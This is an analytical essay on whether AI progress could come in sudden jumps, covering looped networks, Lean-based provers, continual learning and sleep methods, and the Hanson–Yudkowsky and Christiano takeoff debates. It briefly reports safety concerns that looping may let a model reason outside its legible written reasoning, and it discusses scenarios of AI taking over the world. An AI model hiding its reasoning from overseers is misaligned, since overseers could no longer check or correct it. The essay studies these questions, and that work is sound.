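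Looping does help larger language models. In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Nvidia trained looped models with about 4 billion and 30 billion weights. Going from one loop to four raised the average score on ten tests by 7.25 points in the smaller model and 4.75 in the larger. The tests include reading comprehension, common sense, mathematics and code. The smaller model gained most in mathematics, and the larger gained most on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

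The second loop alone brought 79% of the smaller model's improvement, so later loops helped much less. A model with four loops also runs 124 layers instead of 52, which takes about 2.4 times the computation. Ladhak and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size, and spending that extra computation on a bigger model might have produced some of the same gain. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes these models' response to extra loops as unreliable.

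At least one frontier model may already use latent reasoning. Drawing on a report in The Information, Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that Astra loops part of its network. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the model's written reasoning stayed legible. That is close to an admission that Astra uses looping, but Raschka still considered this unconfirmed. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, any looping is modest and probably doesn't account for most of Astra's lead.

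### Language models with proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs. A small, trusted program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how a language model reads what remains to be proved and proposes a step. Lean either rejects the step or accepts it and shows what is left. Proving that *b* = *a* given that *a* = *b* takes one step, which applies the symmetry of equality. Research problems may need thousands of steps, and the model must find useful results in a large library of earlier proofs.

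Lean is close to the perfect checker that repeated sampling needs. It can check a proof without a known answer to compare it with, so it works even on theorems that nobody has proved before, and a thousand failed attempts use up only computation.

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study in which a system of language models and Lean solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to the news site IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

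When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question the mathematician asked. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, leaves that comparison to a separate judge, because a translation can add an assumption or drop a condition. For example, if the translation lets a number be zero where the original requires it to be positive, the proof may be trivial. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) cites, checks a solution against a trusted statement. This prevents a system from changing the problem, but someone still has to write the statement correctly. Mathematicians must also judge how hard a problem was, since some of the hundreds Erdős left may have stayed open because few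 people tried them.

Several companies have built provers of this kind, so the approach does not depend on one laboratory. Most are specialised systems, though general agents can use Lean as a tool. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a software bridge that lets these agents query the state of a proof directly. It also gives two uses outside pure mathematics: checking Rust programs and proving properties of cryptographic protocols. Both are still in or near programming. A medical diagnosis or a legal argument has no agreed formal statement for Lean to check, so this line of research is the narrowest of the four.

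### How independent the lines are

Three of these lines overlap. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems relies on repeated sampling to find solutions worth rewarding, and a proof checker can supply the reward. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper on a Lean prover, cites several earlier provers trained by reinforcement learning, including one from DeepSeek, which made R1. A single advance in checking could therefore improve all three.

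The gains from these lines of research also overlap. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 50 independent tries and a perfect checker raise its success rate to 92%, a gain of 87 points. But if reinforcement learning first raises the model's success rate to 90%, repeated sampling can add at most 10 points on that problem. It may add more on harder problems, but adding up the gains reported in separate papers would count some improvement twice.

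All three also share resources. They usually start from a pretrained base model, so the quality of that model affects all of them. They compete for the same chips, and every solution sampled in training takes computing time that a company could have used to answer customers. They report results on shared benchmarks, such as miniF2F and PutnamBench for provers, and if test problems leak into training data, several lines will appear to advance at once. A large laboratory can also move staff to a line that looks promising, speeding up that line and slowing the others.

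Latent reasoning is more independent of the other lines of research. HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model were trained from scratch, without a pretrained language model, and came from small teams at the Singapore company Sapient and at Samsung. ARC Prize describes their training as a very different approach from the one behind the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 competitions. But much of this independence is lost when latent reasoning is applied to large language models. Nvidia's looped models went through ordinary pretraining, and if Astra does use loops, it combines them with the same reinforcement learning as other frontier models.

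A standard statistical formula shows how much dependence can matter. If *n* gains vary equally and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average varies as much as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent gains. Four lines with a correlation of 0.5 then count as 1.6 independent lines. The 0.5 is illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation. The four lines rely on about two distinct mechanisms, checking answers and changing how the network computes internally. Progress from them should be less even than progress from four independent lines, and a much better base model could lift them all at about the same time. But their gains overlap, so the combined rise could be smaller than the sum of what each line achieves alone.

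## Counting the lines of research: memory and learning after training

Better training and more inference compute help a model answer the current question, but neither lets it keep what it worked out for the next session. Its weights stay fixed after training, and the contents of its context window are lost when the session ends.

Companies have a reason not to change a model's weights after training. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at the company, says people trust a model partly because its behavior stays the same from day to day. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users, which he sees as a problem for security and consistency.

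### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers who do want a deployed model to learn more run into catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as the loss of proficiency on old tasks when a model learns new ones. It happens because each weight helps store many things.

A network with two weights shows this. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero. The first fact is that the input (1, 0) should give 1, and training on it sets the weights to (1, 0). The second fact is that the input (1, 1) should give 0. Training on this fact alone lowers both weights by the same amount, until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The network now gets the second fact right, but its answer to the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have satisfied both facts, but training didn't reach them because the second round didn't penalise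 errors on the first fact.

IBM's article groups the usual remedies into three kinds, and all of them work in this example:

- Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. Alternating between the two facts leads to (1, −1).
- Regularization limits changes to weights that matter for older knowledge. If *w*₁ stays at 1, only *w*₂ can move, and it settles at −1.
- Added capacity gives the new material weights of its own. With the old weights frozen, a third weight that only the second fact uses also settles at −1.

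Each method has a drawback in a large model. Replay requires the old data or a substitute for it, protecting weights leaves less room for new learning, and adding capacity makes the model bigger.

### Context, notes and weights

Developers can keep a model from forgetting by leaving its weights unchanged and giving it memories as text. The alternatives differ in what they can retain and the resources they require.

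| Method | What it can keep | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The exact text of the current session | Computation that rises steeply with length | The model overlooks details, and everything goes when the session ends |
| External notes and retrieval | Facts, plans and rules in writing, for as long as the files exist | Upkeep, and context space when the model reads them | Notes go out of date, or the model fetches the wrong one |
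| Changes to the weights | Facts and practised skills, with nothing to look up | Training, and perhaps a separate version for each user | The model forgets older knowledge, and a wrong fact is hard to remove |

Of these, external notes are the most developed way to remember across sessions. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how Anthropic had two of its models play the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's marker of progress. It had recorded almost everything, and much of it soon went out of date. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. It kept to information the screen would not show again,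 such as strategies it had tried and rules it had set itself. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model in other ways, so better notes cannot explain the whole difference.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the notes. Claude had recorded that a building stood on the east side of a mountain when the building was on the west, so it treated the mountain as already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming on the same folder, in which the model compared its notes with the full log of its play between sessions. The model found the mistake and corrected it, then went straight back to the cave and reached the city beyond in just under 2,000 steps. This is one episode in one game, reported by the company that makes the model, but it shows that an agent can improve between sessions without any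 change to its weights.

Dreaming was already available to some developers. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* describes a research preview in which the software looks for repeated mistakes and useful methods across many sessions and agents. Developers choose how often it runs and can review the changes before they take effect. Being able to review changes partly addresses Goodhart's worry about consistency, because a person can read and delete a note, which nobody can do with a change to the weights.

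### Google's programme: Titans and Hope

Researchers at Google have spent about two years on a more ambitious approach, in which parts of the network keep changing while the model runs. It began with a design called Titans. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents this design as a way to handle very long texts by updating the model's memory as it reads.

The memory is a small network inside the larger one. For each piece of text, the model produces a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to store under it. The memory tries to produce the value from the key, and its weights change according to the error. In the simplest form, the rule is

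new memory = *α* × old memory − *η* × gradient of (memory's output − value)²

where *α* sets how much of the old content survives and *η* how strongly new content counts. If the memory already predicts the value well, the error is small and little changes. Surprising material changes it more. The memory begins each new text from the same learned starting point, so Titans mainly helps with long documents and does not in itself let a model learn from one session to the next.

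*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a range of speeds. An ordinary transformer has only two. Attention, which looks back over earlier text, responds to every new token (a small piece of text), while the feedforward layers, which hold what the model learned in training, never change afterwards. *Nested Learning* replaces the feedforward layers with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Each block collects the corrections from its interval and applies them together. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they hold, and the model can partly recover it from slower blocks, which keep it longer. Hope, the prototype from November 2025, combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also learns to adjust its own update rule.

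Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch at two sizes and compared its average accuracy on tests of language and common-sense reasoning with that of other designs. With 760 million weights, Hope scored 52.3%, Titans 51.7% and an improved transformer 50.1%. With 1.3 billion weights, the scores were 58.0%, 56.8% and 53.4%. Hope's lead grew with size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* notes that the margin is small. Removing the blocks with different speeds lowered Hope's accuracy by 0.8 points, which is most of the larger model's 1.2-point lead over Titans but a small part of its 4.6-point lead over the transformer.

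These tests provide little evidence about lasting memory. To test it, the researchers adapted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and had them learn to recognise new categories of text one after another. Hope did better than the same models relying on their context windows, and better than elastic weight consolidation, a well-known regularization method. In another test, models learned to translate from Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from their training data. The ordinary model did well with one language at a time but lost most of the benefit when it learned both in sequence. Hope with three extra memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's single-language performance. This is the most direct evidence that the approach reduces forgetting, though a sequence of two languages is very short compared with months of use.

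Hope also has a clear weakness in recalling exact details from a text. On one test of extracting information from documents, it scored 41.9%, while transformers scored 67.3%. A variant that adds the new blocks to ordinary attention roughly matched the transformer at finding items hidden in long texts, which suggests that the blocks work better alongside attention than in place of it.

On BABILong, a test that scatters the facts needed for an answer through a very long text, Hope kept its accuracy up to 10 million tokens, while GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. However, only Hope was trained specifically for the test, and without that training its performance also fell sharply. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this comparison is weak evidence about current frontier models. Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting "is not 'solved' in general".

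### The sleep framework

Blocks that update at different speeds still overwrite their contents eventually. The next step in the programme adds an offline phase in which the model takes no new input and moves recent knowledge into slower blocks. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) call this phase sleep and divide it into consolidation and dreaming. The paper dates from June, and Google Research (2026) followed it with a blog post, *The sleep framework*, on 27 October.

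Consolidation begins when a fast block is due for an update that could erase what it holds:

1. The system works out the update but does not apply it yet.
2. It switches on a small set of unused weights in the next slower block.
3. It makes two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the planned update and the new weights.
4. It trains only the new weights, until the student's output resembles the teacher's.
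5. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights for reuse.

This uses added capacity to protect older knowledge, since the new material gets weights of its own.

The model then rehearses by "dreaming", which means writing synthetic training material from a passage or a few examples. A randomly chosen part of the network is switched on during this step to mix in unrelated knowledge. A filter keeps the samples likely to change the model most, plus a few at random. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each remaining sample, and rewards the model for that sample if the copy then does better on a chosen task. Most of this procedure comes from SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data. This kind of dreaming has little in common with Anthropic's, which edits text files and doesn't change the model's weights.

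The table compares sleep with the best competing method in each test. The mathematics rows average the scores from three competitions.

| Test | Model | Before | Best competing method | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 36.7% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 61.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% |
| Questions on one passage, without the text | Same as SEAL | 31.9% | 46.7% (SEAL) | 48.9% |
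| Questions on 200 passages, without the text | Same as SEAL | 31.9% | 43.2% (SEAL) | 46.2% |
| Coloured-grid puzzles | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0% | 72.5% (SEAL) | 80% |

Sleep comes first in every row, but never by much. The puzzle result rests on eight tasks, chosen from those a model this small could solve. With five attempts per task, Sleep's 80% means 32 successes out of 40, and SEAL's 72.5% would be 29.

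In the passage tests, removing dreaming lowers the score for a single passage from 48.9% to 35.7%, close to the 33.4% from ordinary further training. So most of the gain comes from this rehearsal, and SEAL already had a form of it. The best evidence for the new idea, consolidation into fresh weights, comes from the translation test, where accuracy again rose with each extra level of memory.

Repeated self-training has its own risks. Behrouz and colleagues cite work in which models that learned from better-informed versions of themselves lost up to 40% of their performance on unfamiliar problems, and other work in which repeated rounds made training collapse. They argue that consolidating first makes this less likely. *Can an LLM dream?*, a November 2026 paper on an agent with text memory, notes that the sleep experiments did not compare rehearsal on distorted memories with rehearsal on accurate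 ones. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the random mixing in dreams helps for the reason given.

The method gives a model no way to invent a better sleep procedure, although Behrouz and colleagues write that it lets models "recursively improve themselves", which could suggest a feedback loop. People choose when the model sleeps, which tasks its dreams should help with, and how to measure success. The extra weights can be present from the start and stay switched off until a sleep phase needs them. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's post states that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by humans. The post doesn't announce any product that uses the method, and nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

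### Other groups and other architectures

Researchers outside Google are also studying sleep for language models. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee et al., 2026), from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland, proposes offline computation to improve a model's later answers. It appeared a week before Google's paper, according to Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It's About to Put Models to Sleep*. Google's paper lists more than a dozen recent methods in which one model acts as both teacher and student. Most of them count as a single line of research, because they rely on the same mechanism and could fail for the same reasons.

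Oak Lab is a better candidate for a separate line of research. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded it with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call the use of synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations against the real world.

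They therefore disagree with Google's dreaming approach, which trains models on text the models wrote. The passage tests don't settle the dispute, because each dream in them restates information from a real passage, which came from outside the model. The dreams' success shows that rehearsal helps a model absorb a document, but it doesn't show that rehearsal can replace experience.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024. During training, it repeatedly resets a small fraction of a network's least useful units to random values. Its main published success is in reducing a related problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks becomes worse at learning new ones. A network can stay good at learning and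 still forget, so that result doesn't show that these ideas cure forgetting. Oak Lab also aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but it hasn't done so yet.

In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, a broader proposal inspired by brain research, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn by prediction, as the brain does, but lack three things that accompany it in the brain: actions closely tied to predictions, a hierarchy that builds complex ideas from simple ones, and episodic memory. A language model can write that an avocado is soft, for example, without ever having pressed one. In recordings from mice, almost every area of the cortex, including areas that process the senses, responded to movements the animal was about to make.

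Their design separates a network that predicts what will happen from networks that choose what to do. One such action would be looking something up in memory. The design fits Herd's view that abilities support one another, but Rao and colleagues offer it as a proposal, and the demonstrations they cite are small, such as navigation and recognising the parts of an image. They also cite current models' poor results on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that these models generalise badly. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in that series, weaken this part of the case unless Astra's undisclosed design already includes something like what they propose.

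Other companies are pursuing alternatives to the standard language model. Sapient, which built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has published results that outsiders could check. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company whose aims include systems with persistent memory. These companies make it more likely that someone will find a different route, but a company can attract investors without making progress.

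### Whether memory matters out of proportion

The clearest evidence that models lacked long-term memory comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores models on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-4, from two years earlier, scored 27% overall and also zero for memory storage.

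The overall score cannot show how much filling the gap would help. The ten abilities have equal weight, so perfect memory would add 10 points, the same as any other ability. Memory matters more than the others only if it makes them more useful. There is some reason to expect this, since a model that reasons well but forgets its conclusions has to repeat the reasoning each time it needs them.

However, products already supply part of the ability to remember and learn after training. Claude's notes hold facts, plans and lessons from past mistakes, and dreaming can spread those lessons among several agents. Any gains from these features have already begun to show in agents' performance, so the same gains can't also contribute to a later jump. Notes also improve as models do. Fable 5, for example, was better than Sonnet 3.7 at choosing what to write down. Progress on notes is therefore less independent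 of research on reasoning than a count of projects would suggest.

Practised skill is hard to capture in notes. A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans could write down some rules, but not everything she has learned from them, and a model could not reread 50,000 annotated scans before each new patient. This kind of learning probably has to go into the weights, and ordinary products still lack it. Google's sleep framework made large gains on some tests, but only with small models, and it beat the best competing methods by less than eight points.

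Forgetting could nonetheless make its arrival look sudden. Suppose a company updated a model's weights every day, and each update destroyed a fixed share of what the model knew before:

| Loss in each update | Older knowledge left after a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 96% |

The shares are illustrative, and replay could restore some of what each update destroys. But they show how steady improvement in a laboratory measure could turn daily learning from useless to practical within a fairly narrow range of that measure. A company might then switch it on for all its users at once. It could also start earlier with monthly updates, which would leave 89% of older knowledge after a year even if each one destroyed 1%, or limit learning to one customer's narrow task. Commercial pressure and worry about models changing unpredictably both favour these partial versions, so learning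 in the weights is more likely to reach products in stages than all at once.

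## Modelling how separate advances combine

If training on checkable problems, looped networks and lasting memory all improved in the same year, the effect on capability would depend on how the gains combined. They might simply add up, each might be nearly useless without the others, or each might give researchers new things to try. A simple model of each possibility shows when it would produce a sudden jump. The people who disagree about jumps have mostly argued for something close to one of these models.

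### Many small gains that add up

If independent gains of equal size add up, yearly progress varies by about 1/√*n* of its average, where *n* is the average number of gains a year. If they also arrive at random times, the number in each year follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. Progress then reaches at least twice its average in about one year in twenty with four gains a year, and practically never with a hundred.

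If some gains are bigger than others, progress varies more, but how much more depends on the largest gains. Suppose the sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has many small gains and few large ones. With a hundred gains a year, the variation is 14%, compared with 10% for equal gains, and a single gain worth a whole year of average progress is still practically impossible. Now suppose the sizes follow the 80/20 rule at every scale: the largest fifth of gains supply four fifths of the progress, and the largest fifth of those supply four fifths of that share. A single gain worth a whole year then arrives about once in twenty years. A hundred gains this unequal produce very big years about as often as four equal gains would.

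Shared causes also weaken the averaging. By the formula for correlated lines of research, a hundred lines with a correlation of 0.5 between them smooth progress no better than two independent lines. The large number of papers on AI reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee smooth progress.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on large and small insights

The economist Robin Hanson has long defended a view close to the averaging model, mostly against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley date their main exchange, on the blog Overcoming Bias, to late 2008 and a live debate to June 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI very quickly becoming far more capable than humans.

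Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed on a mailing list in 1998. Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he thought progress probably depended on many little insights that take years to pick up. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied by citing a finding from evolutionary biology that the sizes of the mutations behind adaptation fit an exponential distribution.

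Neither point settles much. Hanson's test shows that skill in AI takes time to acquire, but a discovery that takes decades to make can still be simple to state. An exponential distribution of gains supports Yudkowsky's argument only if there are few insights in total, because a hundred such gains a year would still average out.

Hanson later wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply more computing power to old methods, and that the biggest recent ones came from integrating many small contributions. One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He gave new architectures only a little credit. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then to the railway, as each invention gave people something to build on.

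Yudkowsky's main evidence for the importance of a few deep insights is human evolution. He and Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated it in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their impact on the world. He argued that because natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough for nuclear physics, metallurgy and much else that no ape can do. He inferred that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20.

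*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument from differences between people. Einstein's brain was much like those of other physicists, yet he achieved far more, so small differences in design may lead to large differences in results. A commenter on the post objected that this confuses relative with absolute ability, because someone only slightly ahead of everyone else can make many of the discoveries then within reach. The objection works well for Einstein, but it doesn't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

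The later history of AI partly supports both sides. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, sides with Yudkowsky about Cyc, a project in which people entered common knowledge into a computer piece by piece. Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc, Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011, and modern language models do not need it. But those models depend heavily on enormous amounts of text and computation, which fits Hanson's expectation that future AI would get its abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

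They were also arguing about a much larger event than a one-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hanson denied that a new architecture could take one team from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. He could accept a rise of 17.5 index points in three months without changing his position.

### One weak component

Yudkowsky's remark about 19 insights out of 20 suggests a model in which the parts of a system multiply. Suppose that a task requires five skills, perhaps understanding the request, planning, remembering, using tools and checking the work. The system succeeds only if all five work, and they fail independently of one another. Its chance of success is then

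*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

The table starts with all five skills at 0.1 and raises them to 0.9 one at a time. With four skills at 0.9 and one still at 0.1, the system succeeds about 6.6% of the time. Raising the last skill to 0.9 increases this to about 59%.

| Skills at 0.9 | Success on the whole task | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | |
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.008 |
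| 2 | 0.081% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 59% | 52.5 |

Each success rate is nine times the one before it, so the last step, which looks like a jump, is the same size as each of the four before it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. If one skill improved every year, an analyst who had fitted an exponential curve would have predicted 59% and found no jump. Another analyst, who extended the previous year's gain of 5.8 points in a straight line, would have predicted about 12% and found a jump equal to eight years of progress at that rate.

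The exponential curve fits better, but its early part would be very hard to see. On a test of 100 such tasks, a system with two or fewer good skills would most likely score zero, and one with three would have about an even chance of scoring zero. Someone who had only those scores would see no progress for years and then a sudden success, even though the skills had improved at a constant rate.

In this model, a weak skill matters more than the others only because it has more room to improve. Raising a skill from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the system's success rate by nine, whereas perfecting a skill already at 0.9 multiplies it by 1.11. The weak skill also has to improve quickly to produce a jump. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight equal steps over eight years, the success rate rises by about 6.6 percentage points each year.

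A strict bottleneck behaves differently. Here the whole system performs only as well as its weakest component:

capability = the lowest of *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄ and *c*₅

Raising four components from 0.1 to 0.9 now leaves the system at 0.1, and raising the fifth takes it to 0.9 in one step. Changing the scale cannot remove this jump, because the earlier trend was flat. A researcher who tested each component separately would still see the first four advances, and so could anticipate the jump.

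Burnell and colleagues' claim about weak faculties is milder than this because it concerns only some tasks, while an index averages many kinds. If a fifth of the tasks require the missing component, fixing it raises the index by a fifth of the average gain on those tasks.

Partial substitutes make the jump smaller still. If the weak skill is memory and written notes raise it from 0.1 to 0.5, success rises from 6.6% to 33%. A much better memory can later raise success only to 59%. The notes described earlier already partly substitute for memory, so in tasks where they help, the largest proportional gain may have come before learning in the weights arrives.

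### A new method modelled on the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, thinks the missing piece is an entire method. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. He offers the human cortex as proof that such a core exists. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet this one design let humans develop farming, science and space rockets, none of which it evolved to handle.

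He then argues that the new method would appear abruptly. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work up to human understanding from scratch, as Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did at Go. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. A brain-like system would attract little attention or money until it could do things that language models can't, and Byrnes thinks it would have nearly all the parts it needs by then.

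He guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level.

Byrnes explains his difference from other people who expect fast progress with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

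rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone finds the right method, so progress would be abrupt even if the effort stayed the same. Others expect recalcitrance to rise steadily, but expect the effort to grow even faster as AI takes over research.

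Byrnes challenges those who expect smooth progress to name an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. One candidate is inefficiency, since the first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as the finished one. A company with a large data centre could then run it, sell its work and combine it with language models while researchers spent years reducing the computation it needed. Byrnes expects researchers to remove such inefficiencies early, while the method still looks unimpressive, but he gives no example of a comparable AI method that developed this way.

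A second objection is that natural selection keeps changes that help at the time, so each part of the brain probably did something useful before the later parts existed. Most of the design is therefore less likely to be useless without the rest. But engineers might copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. If someone copies a clock and adds the pendulum last, for example, the copy won't keep time until it is finished.

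The cortex is good evidence that a powerful learning method different from today's exists. It is much weaker evidence that the last stage of finding it will be short, and Byrnes presents his figures for that stage as guesses. If he is right, the jump would come from outside the many lines of research on language models, possibly from a small team, and we could not foresee it by adding up progress in reasoning, inference and memory.

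### Old ideas combined into new ones

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. He compared research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. With *n* ideas, the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Each successful pair becomes a new idea, which researchers can then pair with all the others.

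Possible combinations soon outnumber those anyone can try. In the following example, a field starts with ten techniques, and one pair in ten yields a new technique. In the first column of results, researchers test every available pair each year, while in the other two they can test at most 50 a year.

| Year | Techniques, testing every pair | Techniques, testing at most 50 pairs a year | Untested pairs with that limit |
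|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 53 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 85 |
| 3 | 29 | 25 | 143 |
| 4 | 49 | 30 | 225 |
| 5 | 130 | 35 | 333 |

The number of techniques grows explosively if testing is unlimited, but by about five a year under the limit, however many promising pairs remain untested. Weitzman likewise concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by a shortage of possible ideas than by the capacity to turn them into something usable. In his model, the share of combinations that succeed also depends on how much researchers spend on each one, so they cannot escape the limit by testing everything cheaply.

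For AI, testing capacity means researchers' time and computation for experiments. An idea for software built around a model may take an afternoon to try, while a change to pretraining can require a long and expensive run. Results from a small model also may not hold for a large one. If testing capacity is the bottleneck, a new line of research adds more untried combinations but does little to speed up progress.

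The queue could still lead to a jump. If the field in the example could suddenly test all 333 waiting pairs in one year, it would find about 33 new techniques instead of the five expected from the old trend. That is a jump of more than five years in the number of techniques, but not necessarily in capability, because the new techniques might do similar things. Testing capacity could most obviously grow that quickly if AI systems took over much of the experimental work.

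### Christiano's argument that a worse version comes first

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the best-known argument against abrupt change. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would already be extremely valuable, so people would use it, and most of the effects on the world would come before the better system arrived. Competition for money strengthens the argument, because if a company can profitably spend some sum on an AI powerful enough to take over the world, someone could almost certainly have spent half as much six months earlier on one that brought in huge profits.

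Christiano would call a transition gradual if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even the gradual path he expects would be very fast. His view, like Hanson's, allows for a one-year jump on a capability index, as long as useful systems came before it.

Christiano answers the example of chimpanzees by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a quality nobody is optimising can change very quickly when it happens to matter. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI might develop differently from brains, and that the human case still proves that small additions to a design can open up many abilities at once. *Continuing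 the takeoffs debate* also criticises Christiano's answer, but it calls the arguments speculative and reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast transition.

Christiano's conclusion can fail even if a worse version always exists. The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano brings out several ways this could happen:

- **The worse version is worth almost nothing.** Shortly before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a reactor that almost did. When each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction dies out. At 1.001 it grows.
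- **The worse version comes only just before the better one.** The argument says which comes first but not how long the gap will be. Five years would give people time to build and sell it, and five days would not.
- **Few people have been trying.** Christiano agrees that it is easier to make fast gains on something that has received little money. He expects companies to spend heavily on every technology that matters to advanced AI, which would leave few easy gains.
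- **Something prevents people from using it.** Christiano thinks an abrupt change very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, and then one day become willing.

Language models as a whole don't meet the third condition, because companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Byrnes's undiscovered method might meet it, since he expects it to come from people working on small models that few others take seriously.

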